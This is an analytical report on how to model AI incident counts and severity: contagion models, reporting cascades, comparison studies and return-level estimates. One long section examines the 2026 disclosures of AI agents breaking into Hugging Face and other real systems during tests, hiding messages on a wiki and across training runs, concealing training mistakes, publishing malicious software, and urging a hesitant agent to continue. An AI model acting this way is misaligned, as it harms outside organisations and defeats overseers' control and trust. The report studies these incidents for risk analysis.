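One fix is to let the background rate change over time, which *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists among the common extensions of the model. But nobody observes the background separately from the triggered events, so it has to be estimated. As Filimonov and Sornette explain, if the estimate is too low in busy periods, ordinary events look triggered and n comes out too high. If it follows the observed rate too closely, the model counts triggered events as background and n falls towards zero. They found that adjusting for a background estimated beforehand worked reasonably well when the true background varied slowly and only a little, but not when it varied strongly.

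Basing the background on an average day also causes errors. On 18 September 2007, the US central bank cut its interest rate further than investors had expected, and trading jumped. An average day has no such jump, so the model attributes much of the extra trading to earlier trades. Filimonov and Sornette dealt with this in their own work by leaving out days with scheduled economic announcements. Someone studying AI incidents can't leave out the weeks around major incidents, because those are the weeks they need to study.

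For AI incidents, a background rate that rises with AI use over several years should account for the slow trend. It would not account for the effect of a faulty update that stayed in service for three weeks, and that effect would be hard to tell from imitation, which might well act over the same few weeks. A changing background rate can separate uneven risk from contagion only when one acts much faster than the other.

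An attention covariate is a measure of public interest that the analyst adds to the model to account for changes in reporting. For deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues used monthly Google searches for "deepfake". This can help when interest rises for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as an election or a film. But a major incident also raises interest, and publicity is the most likely way for imitators to hear of it. If searches, reporting and imitation all rise together, a model that adjusts for searches will count real contagion as extra reporting, while a model without the adjustment will count extra reporting as contagion. Attention data are more informative when compared with a record that doesn't depend on attention, such as a complete mandatory one. If incidents in that record also rise after heavy publicity, extra reporting can't be the reason.

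### Drug reports after safety alerts

Drug regulators call reporting cascades "stimulated reporting". They worry that a public warning about a side effect will prompt doctors and patients to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested this on the database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was then receiving almost a million reports a year. For 100 drugs, they compared report counts in the two quarters before and the two quarters after the quarter of an FDA alert.

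Reports also rise and fall as a drug's use changes, so the comparison needs a control. For the 43 drugs with a long enough record, Hoffman and colleagues repeated the comparison using a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one. Reports rose after 21 real alerts and 25 sham ones. The abstract gives these as counts out of 100 drugs, but only 43 drugs had a sham alert. Reports rose by 50% or more after seven real alerts and seven sham ones. The median change was 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham ones, a difference chance could easily explain.

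This is decent evidence against a large, general effect that lasts for months. It is much weaker evidence about the first few weeks, because the comparison skips the quarter in which the FDA issued the alert. A six-week surge would often fall entirely within that quarter.

A longer comparison, with four quarters on each side, has a different problem, because the year after the sham alert is also the year before the real one. If reports were climbing and the FDA issued its alert for that reason, the climb would count as a rise after the sham alert. It would also raise the starting point for the real one, making any later increase look smaller. This may explain why, across 61 pairs of a drug and a side effect named in its alert, the median change in reports of that side effect over the longer period was a rise of 59% after sham alerts and a fall of 5% after real ones.

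Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how many people were taking each drug. If an alert led some patients to stop taking a drug, the number of reports could stay the same even if the remaining patients reported more. AdverseEvents, Inc., which employed four of the five researchers, paid for the study.

Several earlier studies found stimulated reporting, mostly for single drugs or groups of drugs. In Italy, reports rose after three of four regulatory warnings. A study of statins found that FDA warnings increased reports of the key side effects but not of side effects in general. The effect may therefore be real for a few well-publicised problems but invisible in an average over many drugs. For AI incidents, it seems best to look for a cascade among incidents of the same kind as the major incident, and to count them by week.

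### Are mass killings contagious?

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known estimate of contagion in deliberate violence. Its main data were 232 killings of four or more people in the United States from 2006 to 2013, compiled by USA Today from FBI records, police documents and news reports. Few killings on this scale go unnoticed, so a reporting cascade is unlikely to explain clusters. Towers and colleagues fitted a self-exciting model in which the effect of each event fades exponentially. They used a running average of the data as the background rate, to allow for long-term trends.

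| US events | Number | Further events triggered by each (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04–0.64) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | below 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00–0.62) | 0.18 |

For mass killings with firearms, the effect lasted 13 days on average, with an interval from 4 to 47 days. Shootings with at most three deaths showed no significant contagion, and Towers and colleagues suggest this is because they are common and less sensational. But the results don't show that smaller events are less contagious, because the estimate for these shootings is 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and only the uncertainty is larger.

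Towers and colleagues found that events close in time were not especially close together geographically, which would make sense if people learn of them from national news. They did not test whether news coverage was responsible, as The Trace (2023) notes in an overview of the research.

Lankford and Tomek (2017), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, used the same 232 killings but found no evidence of short-term contagion when they compared the real clusters with those in 500 simulations with random dates. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They did not rule out copycat effects over longer periods.

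Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that one of the main tests could not have found contagion of the size they had estimated. For that test, Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. If dates were random, about 69% would. The contagion model predicts 71%, and the real figure was 71%. With 232 killings, chance alone moves this percentage by about three points, so the test had almost no power to distinguish contagion from random dates. The two predictions are close because the contagion model predicts extra killings in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and these nearly cancel over 14 days.

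That objection seems right, but the reply's positive evidence is weaker. Towers and colleagues showed that their model described the gaps between killings better than random dates did, both in the original data and in 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017. But the random dates had a constant rate, while the contagion model also had a changing background rate, which could explain some of the better fit. The 2015 paper's comparison was fairer because its models with and without contagion had the same changing background rate.

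Later estimates depend heavily on the background rate. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, held this rate constant but did not assume how contagion fades over time. Across four lists of shootings, they estimated that each event triggered between 0.46 and 0.90 others on average. The highest figure came from a list that Towers and colleagues had also used, where 77% of the triggered events came more than two weeks after the event that triggered them. Boyd and Molyneux think that the earlier model made contagion fade too fast. Alternatively, the rate of shootings may have drifted over the years, and holding the background rate constant made the drift look like slow contagion. They acknowledge that a single background rate may be too simple for one of their lists, in which 40% of the events fall in the last five years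 of a 21-year record.

A similar sign appears in Diouane and Silver's *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026), which covers 200 shootings from 1966 to 2024. They estimated how many shootings in which the attacker dies at the scene are triggered by each shooting that the attacker survives. The estimate was 0.10 before 2000, 0.25 from 2000 onwards and 0.34 for the whole period. Filimonov and Sornette also found a combined figure higher than that of either part when they joined unlike series. The model for the whole period also fitted poorly for shootings in which the attacker died, and Diouane and Silver conclude that the process had changed. The intervals are wide enough that the difference between the estimates could be due to chance.

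Some imitation may be too slow to produce clusters. Diouane and Silver cite a study of copycat attackers in which nearly 80% acted more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. People could likewise copy a published method for attacking AI systems long after the original incident, which would raise the background rate in the register instead of producing a cluster.

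Short-term contagion of mass killings is plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Researchers have argued for years over 232 well-documented events, so a register of 40 AI losses is unlikely to settle the question from dates alone.

### Working through a cluster

Many other causes of clustering can look like contagion in a triggering model, so that model should be used last. The steps below apply this order to the nine losses in the constructed example.

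1. **Re-date each loss by event.** Four of the nine turn out to have happened before the major incident, one of them two years earlier. Five remain.
2. **Remove duplicates.** One loss appears twice, once from the victim's accounts and once from a lawsuit, so four remain. At five independent losses a year, the chance of four or more in six weeks is about 0.3%, so this is still a striking cluster.
3. **Compare severity mixes.** All four losses are below $3 million. In the fitted tail 56% of losses are that small, so four out of four would happen by chance about 10% of the time. This is a weak hint that editors are finding small losses they would normally miss.
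4. **Consult a mandatory record.** If it shows no rise over the same weeks, and covers this kind of loss, a cascade becomes much more likely. California's collision reports can serve this purpose for autonomous vehicles, but no regulator counts deepfake incidents, as Abraham and colleagues point out. Suppose that no such record exists for the four losses.
5. **Trace the causes.** Investigators find that two losses came from the same faulty update as the major incident. In another, a thief used a method that the press had described. Nothing connects the last one to the others, and one unrelated loss in six weeks is unremarkable.
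6. **Fit a triggering model only if enough is left to explain.** Here one of the nine losses looks like contagion, which is far too few for a fit.

With a longer register that includes many major incidents, an analyst could fit the triggering model using several backgrounds, from constant to quickly changing, and report how much n varies. The analyst could also fit each half of the record separately. If n is higher for the whole record than for either half, that suggests a changing background. Another check is to repeat the analysis around sham incident dates, as Hoffman and colleagues did with alerts, but the sham dates should be far enough from the real incidents that the periods don't overlap.

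## The disclosures that followed the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had together disclosed about a dozen more incidents in which AI systems went beyond what a test, a training run or a user had allowed. About half of these incidents had probably happened before the breach, although to someone following the news they would have looked like a wave that came after it.

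### The same incidents by two dates

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The review found three incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was supposed to break into a practice machine but ended up inside a real organisation's systems.

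More disclosures followed in September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026) revealed an episode from earlier in the year. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed six new ones, summarised in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
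| OpenAI models upload files to public sites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January 2026 | September |
| Three incidents with other Claude models | The earliest in April, all by 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | Earlier in 2026, apparently before the breach | 7 September |
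| OpenAI models exchange messages across separate training runs | From 12 May | By 26 August; listed again on 16 September |
| **Hugging Face breach** | From 11 July | 16 July; attributed to OpenAI's models on 21 July |
| Agents in an AISI test act against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol conceals mistakes during training | Probably before July | 16 September |
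| Three other incidents on OpenAI's September list | Not stated | 16 September |

Apart from the breach, the table lists 12 incidents. All 12 were disclosed after the breach, but six clearly or probably happened before it: the uploads, the January attack, at least one of Anthropic's three, the wiki episode, the messages, and the concealed mistakes. The concealed mistakes are counted here because OpenAI was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Five others have no stated date, and only AISI's case certainly happened after the breach.

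Most of the delay came from finding the incidents rather than deciding to publish them. Anthropic disclosed its first three six days after identifying them on 24 July, and AISI took seven days, but the January attack went unnoticed until August. The wiki episode is an exception, because OpenAI had known about it for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*, the company explained that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already reported.

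OpenAI now promises to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines should speed up disclosure in cases like the wiki, but they would have made little difference for the January attack, because a deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six reports as behaviour observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, 11 months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI's staff noticed the October uploads only in the spring. In that case, an analyst who took "the last six months" as the event date would place that incident about half a year too late.

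### Incidents, announcements and notices

A database could easily count the breach more than once. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July, and OpenAI published a full account on 26 August. The first two announcements were five days apart, just beyond the OECD's four-day limit for adding articles to an event. The messages between training runs also appear twice, in OpenAI's August account and apparently on its September list.

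By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This is the largest number in the coverage, but it counts notices rather than incidents. In an update to its first announcement of the breach, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had also used accounts on four other services, so that one incident could account for five notices. If every incident had affected five organisations, 100 notices would mean 20 incidents. But an organisation might also receive a single notice about several incidents. Without event dates, we can't tell from the notices whether incidents became more frequent after July.

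### What the severities show

The companies don't put a monetary value on the damage, so these incidents can't be included in a tail fit like the one for the constructed register, but they can be ranked roughly. In the breach, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Anthropic's worst case, by its own July account, involved a company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. AISI found no real-world harm from its case. In October, OpenAI still regarded the breach as the most severe activity by its models that it had found, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

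One severe incident followed by reports of smaller ones fits a reporting cascade. If severity did not affect which incident came to light first, the first of the 13 would have had a 1 in 13 chance of being the worst. More likely, the breach came to light first because it was large enough for Hugging Face to notice, while most of the others went unnoticed until somebody searched. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the activity in its own systems.

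The ranking also depends on what "severe" means. In July, Anthropic judged that the attack by its model Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. It was later most concerned about a different case, in which its model Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The model had carried on despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The first judgment ranks incidents by harm, and the second by how badly the model behaved. Estimating a return level for harm requires the first ranking, though the second may better predict what the next model will do.

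Before July, companies had already published many milder cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, includes 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which seems right for this report, since the number of incidents such tests produce depends mainly on how often and how hard the testers try. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

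Even an alarming number of minor episodes would be little evidence about the tail. A thorough review could find tens of thousands, many of them from adversarial tests. Suppose a review adds 20,000 episodes to the constructed register, each with a loss below $1,000. None exceeds the $1 million threshold, so there are still 40 exceedances and the 10-year level stays at $25.3 million. Lowering the threshold to include the new episodes would make the fit worse, since they would outnumber the 40 large losses by 500 to one.

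Minor episodes can still be useful as warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to unauthorised access, a rate of

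6 / 141,006 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000 runs.

If the six cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But four of them were runs of the same exercise and attacked the same company. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents and a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2.

The January attack was not among the 141,006 runs, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time, so this one was probably fairly thorough, although Anthropic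 already knew about the four when it started.

Seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first review. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which an attack on an outside organisation was much less likely, not because the tests had become safer.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, 10 of which (8%) included unsanctioned actions. That rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's first rate. Nine of the 10 were among 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope.

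These rates differ so much because each combines the chance that a run has a dangerous set-up with the chance that the model then does harm. When Anthropic recreated a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rate of 4 per 100,000 therefore seems to be low mainly because dangerous set-ups were rare, and a single mistake in a widely used test could raise it many times over.

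### One testing partner, and perhaps one wider cause

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by one outside company, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. In a separate post about outside testing, OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also allowed its models to reach the public internet. This is strong evidence of a common cause. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. If so, they form one cluster under a rule that groups incidents a single repair would have prevented. The cluster lasted at least from January to April, far longer than a 30-day gap between incidents would allow.

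That repair would have prevented neither the breach, which did not involve Irregular's exercises, nor AISI's case, where the internet access was intentional. The three groups do have other things in common. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's list and AISI's case, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both AISI's case and the breach. In all three groups, testers had switched off safeguards that protect released models, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic calculated that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

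Another shared factor is tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model also turned to real systems after failing to reach its practice target. But impossibility can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

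The six most serious cases could form three clusters if the repair is a correct network setting, or one if it is a general change in how companies test models without safeguards. Three clusters is the relevant grouping for an insurer covering Irregular, though a regulator might reasonably choose one.

The stated causes also changed as the investigations continued. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In its later assessment it identified two alignment failures, biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. Anyone who assigned causes in a register in early August would have needed to revise them within weeks.

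### Contagion between runs but not between incidents

No account attributes any of the 12 incidents to imitation of the breach. The only documented link is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents, as happens in a reporting cascade.

Contagion between agents did occur within two of the incidents. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they influenced one another through messages. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the messages and declined to take part. In AISI's test, an agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

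An analyst would therefore be right to find triggering if each run counts as an event, and right to find none if each incident does. The triggering between runs matters for severity because OpenAI's agents could do more by pooling their work than any of them could alone. But it ends when the operators stop the test, so it gives no reason to expect an incident at another company the following month.

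The OpenAI episode also shows that a fixed gap can separate related events. OpenAI's timeline has entries on 12 and 26 May, then on 26 June, 4 July and repeatedly until 19 July. With a 30-day gap, the runs method would put the May events in a separate cluster, since 31 days passed between 26 May and 26 June. But OpenAI's investigation links them to the later events, because unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach.

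AISI's case is the only clearly new incident. It began 14 days after the breach and four days after OpenAI's announcement. Contagion isn't needed to explain this timing, though one case can't rule it out. If Anthropic's four incidents all happened between the start of January and 11 July, their rate alone implies about a 25% chance that at least one serious incident would begin in any given two weeks. Any undiscovered incidents would raise that chance. AISI also describes the test as routine, and the model behind most of the actions had already attacked real systems in one of Anthropic's exercises.

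### The pauses that followed

The organisations behind all 13 incidents reduced their riskiest testing soon after the breach. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks for rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. AISI stopped all related tests on 28 July.

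A quiet August is therefore weak evidence that the breach had no after-effects. If risky testing fell by 80% while the risk per run doubled, incidents would still fall by 60%. Separating these two effects would require each organisation's weekly number of runs and a record of its safeguards, which changed over the same period. By the end of August, Anthropic had a system that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, so later runs are not a fair comparison with earlier ones.

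The series also can't show whether people imitated the breach. Nearly all the incidents in it come from the developers' own searches or from AISI's testing. A criminal who read about the breach and set an AI agent to do something similar would appear, if at all, in a record of attacks. The series leaves out developers that haven't published a review, and OpenAI hasn't finished its review. OpenAI is going through about 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months. Many of the incidents it still has to find may be older than the breach.

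Even for the incidents already public, the missing dates leave it unclear whether the rate rose or fell after the breach. The breach came about nine months after the beginning of October 2025 and about two months before OpenAI's September list. The monthly rate after the breach was about 0.4 times the earlier rate if all five undated incidents happened before it, and about four times the earlier rate if they all happened after it.

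## Clustering is not the same as a changing rate

Suppose we found the missing dates, and they showed more incidents in the two months after the Hugging Face breach than in the two months before. That could be a cluster, which will pass, or the rate may have risen and will stay higher. The 10-year level is still correct as a long-run average after a cluster, but a lasting rise makes it out of date. The harm also may not have changed, and people may be recording a larger share of it.

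| What is happening | Does one incident make another more likely? | Is the true rate stable over the years? | Is the recorded rate stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion, with each incident triggering fewer than one other on average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing use or new capabilities | No | No | No |
| Better or worse detection | No | Yes | No |

### Contagion keeps the long-run average

In a self-exciting process with branching ratio n, each background incident starts a cluster of 1 + n + n² + … incidents on average, counting itself. If n is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − n), and a background rate of μ gives a long-run rate of

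λ = μ / (1 − n).

With 2.5 clusters a year and n = 0.5, the constructed register averages 5 losses a year over a long record. Some months are much worse than others, but the long-run average doesn't change, so the process is stationary.

If n is 1 or more, there is no long-run average. For example, if n is 1.1 and triggered incidents follow two weeks later on average, the expected rate doubles about every three months. A real wave couldn't grow like that for long, because imitators would run out of easy victims or somebody would fix the flaw, and n would fall below 1 again.

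A change in the strength of contagion can also break stationarity. If published attack methods became easier to copy and n rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the long-run rate would go from 5 to 6.25 losses a year with the same background rate.

### How large the trend is

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The average over the whole period is about 75 a year, but the 2026 rate is

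177 / (321/365) ≈ 201 a year.

The average is about fifteen times the 2023 count and less than two-fifths of the 2026 rate. It is close to the 2025 count only because a rising series has to pass through its average at some point. Using the average to plan for 2027 means assuming that attacks will fall by more than 60% from the 2026 rate.

Clustering alone explains these figures poorly. With a constant rate and a branching ratio of 0.5, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about 17, so a year with only 5 attacks would be four standard deviations below the average. The branching ratio would have to be about 0.85 to bring 2026 within two standard deviations. Even then, the probability of four yearly counts coming in rising order by chance would be only 1 in 24.

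The site's compilers warn that their counts of published reports show what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened. Part of the rise could therefore come from security firms looking harder for signs of AI.

The kind of attack has changed too. In 2024, AI only assisted human attackers in all 27 cases. The compilers judged that AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 and in 79 of the 177 in 2026. Assisted attacks rose only from 67 to 98 between 2025 and 2026, so most of the growth came from the newer kind. If the newer kind has a different range of losses, the tail is changing along with the rate, and a single fit to all 289 cases would describe neither kind well.

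Broader databases have grown more slowly. The OECD's monitor added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's monthly count had reached 435 by the start of 2026, and that the AI Incident Database went from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

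The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which can mislead someone interested in rates. If the total number of reports tripled, a theme whose share halved would still have 50% more reports.

Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that AIID keeps revising its counts for earlier years. When AIID's editors added almost a hundred incidents in February and March 2025, Atherton noted that some were older ones they had missed. The latest year is usually the least complete, which makes growth look slower than it is, but if editors search more thoroughly than they used to, growth looks faster than it is. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

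The number of recorded incidents is the amount of AI use, times the number of incidents per use, times the share of incidents that are recorded. If use tripled and the share recorded rose by half, the count would rise 4.5-fold even if the number of incidents per use stayed the same. The counts alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

### When only detection changes

The constructed register has 5 losses above $1 million a year, and its 10-year level is $25.3 million. Suppose it has recorded only 20% of such losses, whatever their size. The true rate is then 25 a year. One loss in 50 exceeds $25.3 million, so a loss that large happens every two years, not every ten.

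Now suppose that better searching raises the recorded share to 60%, while the harm stays the same.

| Share recorded (constructed example) | Losses recorded per year | Apparent return period of $25.3 million | Apparent 10-year level, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 years | 25.3 |
| 60% | 15 | 3.3 years | 46.0 |
| 100% | 25 | 2 years | 60.2 |

The number of recorded incidents triples and the apparent return period falls by two-thirds, although nothing has become more dangerous. The new estimate is still better, because the old one was so far from the truth. A regulator who correctly attributed the rise to reporting would still be wrong to go back to the old 10-year level.

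This doesn't show up in the estimates of σ and ξ. If detection doesn't depend on severity, the recorded losses are a random sample of all losses, so the tail has the same shape whether 20% or 60% of losses are detected.

A reporting cascade that adds only mild incidents is an exception. If the new entries are all below the threshold, they don't enter the fit. They cause more trouble if they are all between $1 million and $5 million and the register already held every loss above $5 million. The original estimate of the risk of a $25.3 million loss then remains correct, but an analyst who updated λ to 15 and kept the old σ and ξ would wrongly raise the 10-year level to $46 million.

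The remedy is to move the threshold above the range where detection changed. About ten of the 40 losses exceed $5 million, or 1.25 a year, and by threshold stability their scale is $4 million with the same ξ. The 10-year level is then

5 + 8 × (√12.5 − 1) = $25.3 million,

as before. The price is having only ten losses to fit.

Detection can also get worse. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that the few current sources on how attackers use AI may deteriorate as AI gets better at hacking. For example, attackers who run an open model on their own machines leave no logs with an AI company. Recorded attacks could then level off while the total number kept rising, and a statistical model fitted to the records would show a falling rate of growth.

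### Dividing by exposure

Growth in use is the easiest cause of a trend to correct, provided that someone has measured the use. If E is the exposure in a given month, such as miles driven, and r is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, the expected count is E × r. A regression for counts usually works with logarithms, so

log(expected count) = log E + log r.

The analyst supplies log E as a known quantity, called an offset, and estimates only r. Doubling use then doubles the expected count without looking like an increase in risk.

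Abraham and colleagues did something similar for autonomous vehicles, using the miles that companies report to California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count of incidents was almost flat, but incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They take this to mean that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the counts. They may well be right, but the fall has a p-value of 0.274, so chance could easily have produced it.

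Few uses of AI have a direct measure of how much people use them. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated tool availability from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight open-source deepfake tools, with each bookmark's weight halving every 24 months. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues adjusted for tool availability and media attention, the main break came in March 2022. The overall pattern held with half-lives of 6 and 12 months. But bookmarks measure interest among programmers, not the number of fakes made, and Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the supply of tools.

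The exposure must also include only cases where the incident could plausibly have happened, which excludes most of the transcripts Anthropic added in its second scan.

To turn an incident rate per use into a return level, the analyst must also multiply it by future use. An insurer covering one company can ask how much the company plans to use its systems, but a regulator who wants a national 10-year return level has to forecast ten years of AI use, which might be harder than forecasting the incidents directly.

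### Letting the rate change

When nobody has measured exposure, the analyst can let λ, σ or ξ change over time. Suppose the rate of the 40 losses in the constructed register grew by 25% a year, from about 2 in the first year to 9.6 in the eighth. The average is still 5 a year, but the 10-year level under the eighth year's conditions is $36.2 million, compared with $25.3 million at a constant rate.

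With only 40 losses, it seems best to let λ change and keep σ and ξ fixed, unless there is clear reason to think the kind of harm has changed. Even the growth rate is hard to estimate. If the losses are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45% a year.

Clustering makes the growth rate harder to estimate. If the losses come from a self-exciting process with n = 0.5, chance variation in the yearly counts is about twice as large, and the interval runs from a 7% annual decline to 67% growth. A trend and contagion can be mistaken for each other, for example when one bad cluster falls near the end of a short record.

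An analyst can look for sudden breaks in the rate instead of a smooth trend. Abraham and colleagues applied the same break-finding method to AIID's vehicle incidents and to California's mandatory collision reports. They found three breaks in AIID and five in the collision reports, and only two coincided. The collision reports had breaks in April 2020 and August 2023 that do not appear in AIID. Abraham and colleagues link these to changes in testing during the pandemic and to Cruise's suspension, although the suspension came two months after the August break. Breaks in a series based on press coverage are therefore weak evidence about when the harm changed.

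### A level for particular years

If the rate is changing, "once in ten years" no longer has a clear meaning, because it matters which ten years. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose naming the years and the acceptable risk instead. The design life level is the severity that has a probability p of being exceeded at least once between a stated start and end. If F₁(x) is the chance that the worst event of the first year stays below x, F₂(x) the same for the second year, and so on for N years, and if the years are independent, the level is the x for which

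F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × F_N(x) = 1 − p.

In their invented example, engineers are building a dike to last from 2015 to 2064 and will accept a 5% chance of a flood over the top in that time. The typical yearly maximum water level and its spread both grow by 0.2% of their starting value each year. The dike has to withstand 11.5 metres. If the engineers assumed conditions would stay as they were in 2015, they would build for 10.9 metres, and the actual chance of a flood would be about 6.5%. A dike in service from 2065 to 2114 would have to withstand 12.6 metres.

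Rootzén and Katz object to keeping the return period by defining it as the expected wait until the next exceedance, because that wait depends on what happens after the dike is gone. For 11.5 metres, the expected wait is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk to the dike is the same in both cases.

For a register of losses, F for any year is exp(−λH̄(x)), with that year's λ. Write Λ for the sum of the λs over the chosen years. The design life level is then

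x = u + (σ/ξ)[(Λ/c)^ξ − 1], where c = −log(1 − p).

If the rate is constant and p is 63%, then c is 1 and this is the ordinary return level. Rootzén and Katz consider a 63% risk completely unacceptable where exceeding the level would be a catastrophe.

Suppose an insurer wants to know the loss that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in the next five years. The answer depends on whether and how the incident rate changes over that period.

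| Rate of losses above $1 million (constructed example) | Expected losses in the next five years | Level with a 10% chance of being exceeded, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the long-run average of 5 a year | 25 | 59 |
| Grew by 25% a year, then stays at 9.6 | 48 | 82 |
| Grows in a straight line | 59 | 92 |
| Continues to grow by 25% a year | 99 | 119 |

If severities within a cluster rise together, the analyst makes a separate correction for clustering by also multiplying Λ by the extremal index, θ. With θ = 0.5, the last figure in the table falls from $119 million to $84 million. Correcting for growth raises the return level while correcting for clustering lowers it, so someone who confuses the two could adjust in the wrong direction.

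### The case for keeping a constant rate

A trend model can be more misleading than the constant rate it replaces. Rootzén and Katz concede that different forms of trend may be almost indistinguishable in the record yet imply quite different futures. In the constructed register, a straight line fitted to the same eight years rises from 1.3 losses a year to 8.7, while steady percentage growth rises from 2.0 to 9.6. No test could distinguish the two with 40 losses, but over the next ten years the straight line predicts 145 losses and percentage growth predicts 400.

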